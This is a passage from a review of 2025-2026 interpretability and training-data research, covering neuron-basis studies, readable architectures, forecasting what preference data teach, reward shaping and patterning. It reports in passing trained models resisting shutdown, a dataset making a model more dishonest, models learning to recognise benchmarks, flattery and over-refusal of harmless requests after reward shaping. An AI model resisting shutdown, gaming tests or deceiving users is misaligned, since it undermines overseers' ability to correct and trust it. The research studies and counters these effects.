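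Practical tests were discouraging too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt missing from the training examples. An ordinary probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. In AxBench, a benchmark that Potts helped to create, sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods at steering, though a later paper argues that they can outperform those methods.

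### The pragmatic programme and its critics

DeepMind's team responded by making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It then moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. The team chooses a measurable task that stands in for the problem and judges a method by its results on that task. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

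*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead".

Critics of this programme worry about which research it will favour. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need a lot of resources but have to compete on the same score with methods that need fewer and ignore a model's internals. Only research that beats those methods then survives, even if other work would have produced more understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. That is true, but it is also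 true of people whose theories never had any uses.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who has continued to work towards full explanation, makes a better case for it. Two accounts of a model can give the same predictions for every test that researchers have run but different predictions for a new situation. Researchers could distinguish between them by explaining the mechanism, but not by achieving a higher score on the existing tests.

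Anthropic has also moved towards immediate uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into understandable components and now gives priority to work that could affect safety within about 18 months. Urgency is one of the main reasons. Anthropic's models have become better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

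### The return to neurons

While the largest teams were lowering their ambitions, other researchers went back to studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations based on neurons need no more parts than those based on sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

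The debate became much more public in October, when Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including him, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, detected a V shape common to both. He and Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later layer reads that combination.

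His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added ordinary architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts together.

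Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Each neuron can activate positively or negatively, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many poles that appear to mix jobs are the result of what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

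Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations he includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting positive and negative activations separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two units with one function each.

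In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what activates each neuron and what later layers do with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

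Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on the comparison. Under the round-number scaling formula used earlier, a model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.09. Adding 2.9% brings it to 2.15, about what a balanced model would reach with a third of the computation. This is only a rough guide to Qwen, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute substantially to its predictions. Bushnaq had made a similar point, that large models might lose 95% of their circuits and still get most common predictions roughly right.

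Tigges and colleagues then tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their activity. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. AI agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

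These are real predictions, but 95% accuracy is less impressive when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A monitor for rare, dangerous behaviour would have the same problem.

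The sparsity result also came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
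| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire's model also has an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that expert, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. An explanation of one token that lists 286,000 neurons is not much use, even if every neuron has a clear name.

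### What a neuron writes

A neuron's effect on the rest of the network is simpler than the list of things that activate it. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons add to this total as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, John's. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely in the model's output.

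Shone and Dunlap, as part of an Anthropic fellowship, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The vectors a neuron wrote also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that translates a neuron's vector into words. The lens estimates how a small change inside the model affects its later output, and averages this estimate over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text adds a lot of noise to the average, and that a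 version of the lens that filters it out is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### The objections to "already clean"

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three objections to Cammarata's essay. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

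Potts's first objection was fairer in October than it is now, since the two November studies supplied measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, although they seem to conflict. Someone might know the meaning of 90% of the words in a legal code and still be unable to predict how a case would turn out. Cammarata himself says it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what makes a group of parts a circuit.

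testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a more useful test than another count of clean neurons. Researchers should try their descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and check whether the descriptions predict its behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Developers most need predictions for unusual inputs like these.

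### From reading parts to changing them

There is better evidence that neurons are useful for changing behaviour than that they allow general prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did, although the neurons had not been trained for steering.

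Developers use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and check the result by asking the model questions. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who relied on the model's answers would have thought the unlearning had worked.

A small OpenAI model with most of its weights forced to zero is a better example of predicting behaviour from a mechanism. The model had to decide how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list in Python. The researchers found that an attention head averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Two signals of strength 1 average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty, although the correct answer is the same. The researchers therefore predicted, before testing, that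 long lists would make the model answer wrongly, and they did.

### Networks built to be readable

That prediction was possible because the researchers had trained the network to have few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotation marks uses two neurons, five channels of the running total, and two channels inside one attention head.

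OpenAI's researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered weights inefficiently. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. On a small scale, they have tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model alters the ordinary one.

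Guide Labs, a company in San Francisco, puts the readable part near the model's output instead. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before choosing a token, the model expresses its internal state in terms of about 33,000 concepts that people or other models have labelled and about 100,000 that it found for itself. The score for each possible token is then

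score = sum of (concept strength × that concept's weight for the token) + remainder.

If "medicine" adds 2.1 to the score for "dose", other concepts add 0.4, and the remainder adds 0.3, the total is 2.8. A developer then knows that switching off "medicine" will lower the score to 0.7. Guide Labs reported that concepts made up more than 84% of the contribution to tokens, and its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, said the model was about 90% as capable as comparable models.

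This kind of readability takes far fewer resources than OpenAI's, and it allows exact changes to the final step. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why "medicine" had that strength, because ordinary network layers calculate it. A concept can also carry information that its label doesn't cover, a problem researchers had already found in image classifiers built on the same principle.

The easiest networks to read are built without training. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, and in 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which turns RASP programs into weights. For example, a program can calculate what share of the tokens so far were the letter x by marking each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then using an attention head to average the marks. Every part has a known purpose,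 so researchers use these networks to check whether interpretability methods give the right answer. This approach is limited to tasks that someone can write a program for, and nobody can write one that holds a conversation.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to facts in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*. They found a formula that sets the weights of a feed-forward layer to store a list of facts without training, and the layer works inside a transformer. The number of weights grows in proportion to F × log F for F facts, which is as compact as information theory allows. Developers can also edit the facts without retraining. This is fully deliberate design, but it works because facts, unlike honesty and good judgement, can be listed in a table.

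### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what experts knew. This helped at first, but progress slowed, and search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, overtook the systems built on expert knowledge. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover them itself.

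This argument applies most strongly to Guide Labs, which labelled 33,000 concepts in advance, although its model also finds a larger set for itself, which partly answers the objection. OpenAI has not built human concepts into its sparse models, but a method that needs at least 100 times as much computation for the same ability will struggle to compete. However, Sutton's examples mostly concern performance, such as a chess program that was weaker than its rivals because it used an expert's rules. A customer might accept a slightly weaker assistant in return for knowing what it will do.

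Tom McGrath replies in his essay for Goodfire that under intentional design, gradient descent would still construct the parts of a network, and developers would not write them by hand or build in human rules of thumb. Developers would use interpretability and the judgement of other AI models to influence which changes each piece of data makes. McGrath thinks this is consistent with Sutton's lesson because it uses more computation for backpropagation, the general procedure that calculates gradients.

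Potts gives a precedent in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Early transformers tracked word order with a fixed code for each position. Researchers studied the limitations of these codes and, without building in any knowledge of language, replaced them with better ones that helped models handle very long texts. Registers and induction heads also led to designs of this kind.

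McGrath's reply rebuts the charge of hand-coding. It is less convincing about human categories, because a developer has to describe in words what a model should learn from an example, and the model's features may not divide up the world as those words do. McGrath accepts that intentional design is limited by researchers' ability to interpret models. But developers only need to identify the parts of the network that a particular set of training data would change, and to know that changing them differently will have the intended effect. They don't need a complete explanation of the network.

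## Predicting and choosing what training data teach

Developers choose a model's training data, but they often can't predict what the data will teach. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a dataset about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered after the model's release.

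They also tested how well experts can foresee such effects. They built 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. One contains ordinary questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and predicted which of eight listed behaviours each would produce. They picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce in 63% of trials. A random guess would have been right half the time, because most datasets produced several of the eight.

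A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, at 86%. It earned part of that score by often answering that the trained model would resist being shut down. This was true of 67% of the datasets, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so ordinary data should be easier.

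Two other groups take measurements inside the model to try to improve on reading the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) forecast what a dataset will teach and then try to remove the unwanted lessons. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from the internal structure they want and calculate which data would produce it.

### How a reward tilts a model

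Bhalla and colleagues, a team at Goodfire, start from a standard result about post-training. Developers want answers that earn a high reward, but they don't want the model to drift far from the original, which already writes fluently. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

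Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures drift and is zero if the model has not changed. A larger β increases the penalty for drift.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The gain from adding a little probability to answer y is r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

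p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is therefore the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Theorists call this an exponential tilt.

Suppose that 20% of the original model's answers flatter the user, and that the reward gives flattering answers a bonus of 1.39β. Since e^1.39 is about 4, training multiplies the odds of flattery by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so half the answers now flatter the user. If the developer subtracts the bonus from the reward, the odds don't change and flattery stays at 20%. Subtracting half the bonus results in 33% flattery, and subtracting twice the bonus results in about 6%.

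In practice, a reward combines many traits in one number. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a sum of separate scores, one for each trait, so that a developer can subtract the scores for unwanted traits. This avoids side effects only if the traits are independent. If the flattering answers are also the warm ones, penalizing flattery will also make the model less warm.

### Forecasting the lessons in a dataset

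The main test used Dolci, the public post-training data behind Olmo 3. Its preference data consist of about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The model may learn any consistent difference between the two, whether or not anyone intended it to.

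The first forecast looks for such differences across the whole dataset:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 clusters, including one for Jewish and Christian religious texts.
3. Group the pairs by the clusters that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was the preferred one.
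4. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a cluster appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
5. Keep the results that point the same way in both halves of the data, and have a language model describe them.

The subtraction in the fourth step matters because preferred answers might simply be longer, and so contain more of nearly everything.

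A second way to make a forecast is to find the prompts in which a group of features is most active, then compare the preferred and rejected answers to those prompts with the answers to all the others. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests, a difference that an average over the whole dataset would obscure.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The first forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9), and the second for 58%. The second forecast is harder to make because a group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

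The fits are good, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts came from Dolci and the researchers measured the changes with the same autoencoder they used for the forecast. Predicting side effects on unrelated prompts, which people find hardest to foresee, would be a harder test. The fits also don't show that the autoencoder was necessary. A language model could read the pairs and describe the differences, and the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this approach would be competitive.

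The forecasts uncovered lessons that nobody would have wanted in a public dataset. Some pairs reward a model for complying with dangerous requests, and Llama's rate of harmful responses on safety tests outside Dolci rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. Others teach it to recognise which benchmark a question comes from, which makes its test scores less trustworthy. Still others reward crude fan fiction, or links in answers on sensitive subjects. After training, the model's answers to 100 prompts on such subjects contained 412 broken links, up from 37.

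Dolci also teaches models to flatter users who ask about physics. In one pair about the double-slit experiment, the preferred answer opens with "Great questions!" and tells the user that confusion shows deep thinking. The rejected answer gets to the physics sooner. Bhalla and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often such a forecast is wrong.

### Four ways to remove a lesson

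Once a developer knows that training data teach an unwanted trait, the simplest remedy is data filtering, which removes the examples that teach it, or only the words that do. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction that asks for the trait, such as "Use emoji liberally". The examples then show emoji as a response to the instruction, so the model is less likely to learn to use emoji when not asked. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic used the same idea when it told a model during training that cheating was acceptable.

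The other two methods use the model's internals. Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that the model already shows the trait and has less to learn from the examples. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward:

new reward = r − λs,

where s is a measure of the trait, usually read from the activations, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

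In DPO, reward shaping changes how much each preference pair updates the weights. The update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the model already favours the preferred answer. At a margin of 0, this factor is 0.5. If the preferred answer shows much more of the unwanted trait than the rejected one, reward shaping might raise the margin from 0 to 2, which reduces the factor to 0.12. The pair stays in the dataset, but the model learns much less from it. Reversing the sign of the correction strengthens a trait, which filtering cannot do.

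The researchers first tried the four methods on traits they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the training data to be cheerful, formal, overconfident, unwilling to take sides or full of references to goblins. All four methods substantially reduced these traits, though filtering individual words worked less well for traits spread over a whole answer, such as formality. Inoculation prompting worked without access to the model's internals, so this test gave no general reason to prefer methods that need it.

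### Internal tools against plain ones

The results on what Dolci itself teaches vary by trait. For unwanted formatting, such as bold type, tables and emoji, the best methods were reward shaping and filtering individual words, both guided by readings of the model's internals. They generally did better than inoculation prompting or dropping whole examples. But the comparison left out an obvious alternative, which is filtering individual words by text search alone. A text search can find every emoji, and the researchers used such searches to label the data for training their probes.

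In the formatting tests, penalising one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well, because the traits were not independent. Single autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting.

For safety, Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They scored each answer by how strongly it activated a direction linked to refusal, then used the scores to filter pairs, steer the model or shape the reward. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses for the best setting of each method they report:

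| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% |

Reward shaping worked best on every model, with little loss of general ability, but it made the models more cautious. The 8-billion-weight model answered 98.8% of a set of harmless requests after ordinary DPO, 96.0% with filtering, and 84.4% with reward shaping, which is lower than before DPO. A developer who worries about needless refusals might reasonably choose filtering.

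The effect of steering depended on which answers the researchers applied it to. In the 70-billion-weight model, steering the preferred answers left harmful responses at 17.9%, while steering the rejected ones brought them down to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the internal tools clearly worked better than prompting on safety. The safety tests are weaker evidence about plain filtering, because the filter also used the internal refusal score. A classifier that only read the text might have selected mostly the same pairs.

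The narrower lessons were much harder to remove. Lower figures are better throughout this table:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Filter using internal features | Filter using text search | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 28% | not reported | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction (score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.83 | not reported |
| Invented links (number) | 37 | 412 | not reported | 354 | 399 |
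| Praise in physics answers (score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | not reported | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the plain filter reduced them the most. It dropped every pair whose preferred answer matched a search for web addresses, nearly 4% of the data, but undid only about 15% of the increase. The model must have learned most of the habit from the remaining data. The researchers suspect that fan fiction is a similar case, because they found a much larger group of such examples in the data from an earlier stage of training. Knowing which examples explicitly teach a behaviour is therefore not enough to prevent it.

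Sycophancy in general barely responded to reward shaping. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and the preference pairs contained little information about sycophancy that the method could use. Making the model more playful was easy, but its general ability fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the intervention.

Apart from the safety tests, all these experiments used the same 8-billion-weight model, so they don't show whether forecasts as good as R² = 0.9 are possible for larger models. A result from Ye and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion. But among the datasets whose effects their automated readers all failed to predict, the figure was only 53%. The Dolci experiments also covered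 only preference tuning, whereas much of the misbehaviour in recent agents involves long tasks and reinforcement learning.

### Working backwards from structure to data

Wang and Murfet, of the research organisation Timaeus, describe a model's internal structure with a list of numbers. One number might measure how sensitive the model's loss is to changes in a particular attention head. A susceptibility is the rate at which such a number changes when a developer gives slightly more weight to one kind of training text. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

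Researchers can estimate susceptibilities without retraining the model. They nudge its weights at random many times, keeping them close to their trained values, and record how the overall loss and the loss on one particular token rise and fall together. If χ is the table of all the susceptibilities, then for small changes

change in structure = χ × change in data.

Wang and Murfet invert this equation to find the data for a structure they want:

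change in data = χ⁺ × desired change in structure.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. Many changes to the data may have the same effect on the structure, and the pseudo-inverse selects the smallest.

Take a model with two structures and two kinds of text. The first kind of text affects only the first structure, with a strength of 2, and the second affects only the second structure, with a strength of 0.5:

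χ = (2, 0; 0, 0.5), so χ⁺ = (0.5, 0; 0, 2).

To change the first structure by 1, the developer increases the weight of the first text by 0.5, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. To change the second structure by the same amount, the developer increases the weight of the second text by 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. Weakly coupled structures therefore need the largest changes to the data, and measurement errors affect them most. If both strengths are 0.1 lower than the developer thinks, the first structure changes by 0.95 and the second by only 0.8. If a strength is zero, changing the weight of that text has no effect on the structure.

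Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in a text. Their model had two layers of attention, 16 heads and 3 million parameters. The susceptibilities linked the circuit to tokens that complete a repeated phrase, such as the later parts of a rare biological term on its second appearance. The researchers multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models at each setting.

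Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of zero, but formed earlier and became stronger with double or quadruple weight. Models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while models with normal weight had one or two. The normal weight gave the lowest loss on the original text, so strengthening the circuit did not make the model better overall.

The prediction was correct but not demanding. Researchers already knew that these heads depend on repetition in the data, and a simple search for repeated phrases would have found many of the same tokens.

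### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment is more impressive because the right data are not obvious. A small transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets by whether the brackets match properly, as they do in (()()). The training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't match. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking that the brackets are properly nested or by only checking that there are equal numbers of each. Researchers can test which rule it has learned with the missing strings, which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts.

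When two solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian theory favours the simpler one. Wang and Murfet measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low if the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much. With n training examples, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are roughly

n^(difference in λ).

The bracket task has 200,000 training examples, so a difference of 0.5 would give odds of about 450 to 1. A developer who could make the unwanted rule slightly more complex might therefore greatly change the outcome.

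The researchers used models that had already learned one of the two rules to measure how 1,024 strings affected each rule's complexity. The strings that most increased the complexity of nesting, relative to counting, were nearly valid ones with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))). The theory predicted that these strings would push models towards counting, even though both rules reject them. Someone designing the data by intuition might instead expect such near misses to teach a model to check the nesting carefully.

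Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 near misses, put two copies of each into the training data in place of other invalid strings, and trained 100 models. All 100 learned to count, and their average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.4%, compared with 31.0% for 100 models trained on the original data. A second dataset, meant to favour nesting, contained many strings in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and it raised the average accuracy to 49.7%.

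The first of these results is a clear success for deliberate design, since the researchers predicted the outcome from measurements and it happened every time. The second is weaker, because a developer who wanted nesting would still have failed to get it about half the time. Wang and Murfet had meant the new data to make counting more complex, but measurements showed that it made both rules simpler, and simplified nesting more than counting.

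In this task, a developer could teach the nesting rule more easily by adding some of the missing strings with the correct label. Patterning would be more valuable where nobody can supply examples that separate the good rule from the bad one. But Wang and Murfet's measurements required models that had already learned each rule, and they used the missing strings to tell these models apart. A developer worried about a rule that no model has learned yet could not start this way.

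### What patterning assumes

The equation for patterning is a linear approximation, so it is accurate only for very small changes to the data. The dataset of near misses replaced about 18% of the training examples. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of this change may explain why their second dataset worked differently than planned.

Wang and Murfet also assume that training resembles Bayesian inference. Their theory describes an average over all possible weights, in which those that fit the data well count for more. Gradient descent instead follows a single path to one set of weights. Some evidence suggests that the two tend to favour the same solutions, but they call this a hypothesis, not a theorem. In their bracket experiment, models trained on the original data split between the two rules, so the random starting weights and the order of the examples evidently matter too.

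The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet argue that as models get larger, the computation needed to measure one finished model grows more slowly than the computation needed to train it. That advantage would shrink if developers had to score every token in the training data, because larger models also train on more data. The researchers suggest training a second model to estimate the scores, or adjusting the data only at critical moments in training.

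### Other ways to connect data with behaviour

An older method, the influence function, estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. It is the same kind of calculation as a susceptibility, but it measures changes in what the model predicts rather than in how it works inside. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, thousands of times larger than the model used for patterning. Influence functions are most useful for tracing a behaviour someone has already noticed back to its source. A developer can then remove the responsible examples and retrain, which is a better-informed kind of guess-and-check.

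Developers can also choose data by testing a hypothesis about what models learn from them, without measuring the models' internals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes one such hypothesis. Training data contain a great deal of text about AI escaping human control, which may lead models to predict that AI will misbehave and then to act accordingly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaving well and badly.

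*Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models more misaligned. Cutting back on text about bad behaviour lowered the score only to 31%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. This controlled experiment gives developers reason to expect that adding documents about well-behaved AI will improve a model's behaviour, but not to expect a particular score.

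In May 2026 Anthropic reported a related method, in which a model first learns the contents of the document that sets out how it should behave. This changes how the model generalises from the alignment training that follows. Both methods aim to shape a model's broad character, so a developer who wanted to stop a model inventing links would probably still need a more specific method.

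## Training with signals from inside the model

Changing the training data is an indirect way to control what a model learns, and filtering did little to stop Bhalla and colleagues' model from inventing links. A developer could instead use readings of the model's activations during training to influence what the model learns. Researchers have tried several ways to do this on small and medium-sized models. In the best-known experiment, Goodfire reduced a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by 58%, but most of the reduction came from corrections inserted while the model was writing, and only a small part came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself.

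### Goodfire's proposal

In February 2026, Tom McGrath of Goodfire set out the company's plan for intentional design. He compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, one that doesn't measure its results as it runs. A toaster is open-loop if it heats for two minutes however the bread looks. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room temperature and adjusts the heating. McGrath wants interpretability to supply the measurements during training, and new training methods to act on them.

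His example is a text in which the writer does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire runs a sparse autoencoder on the text and gives each feature a score:

score = average over tokens of (feature strength × slope of the loss along the feature's direction).

Suppose that on a typical token the pirate feature has a strength of 5 and the slope along its direction is −0.4. Multiplying these gives a score of −2.0. An arithmetic feature with a strength of 2 and a slope of −0.3 scores −0.6. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so this text pushes the model more towards the pirate feature than the arithmetic one. In Goodfire's own analysis, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning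 with "So".

Because the features have labels in plain English, developers could use a person's complaint about pirate talk to identify which parts of the update to drop, or even reverse. McGrath imagines a language model doing this for every training example, guided by a written set of principles. A sentence of feedback contains much more information than the single number that reinforcement learning normally uses. He concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as training on pairs of pirate and plain solutions. But his method would need no extra data and could make a different choice for each example.

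McGrath writes that algorithms for choosing among lessons exist but does not describe one. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said Goodfire was withholding some results for commercial reasons and because some of the methods might turn out to be dangerous. The public evidence for intentional design therefore comes mostly from related methods that other researchers invented.

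He also lists unsolved problems. A feature's meaning may drift as training changes the network, which would make its label out of date. Agents produce very long sequences of actions, which are hard to interpret. His method of splitting up the gradient, which he calls "somewhat hacky", inherits the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

McGrath reports very poor results from the obvious way to stop the pirate lesson, which is to remove the part of the gradient that points in the pirate direction before updating the weights. Many parts of a network can produce pirate speech, so if the developer blocks one, training strengthens another.

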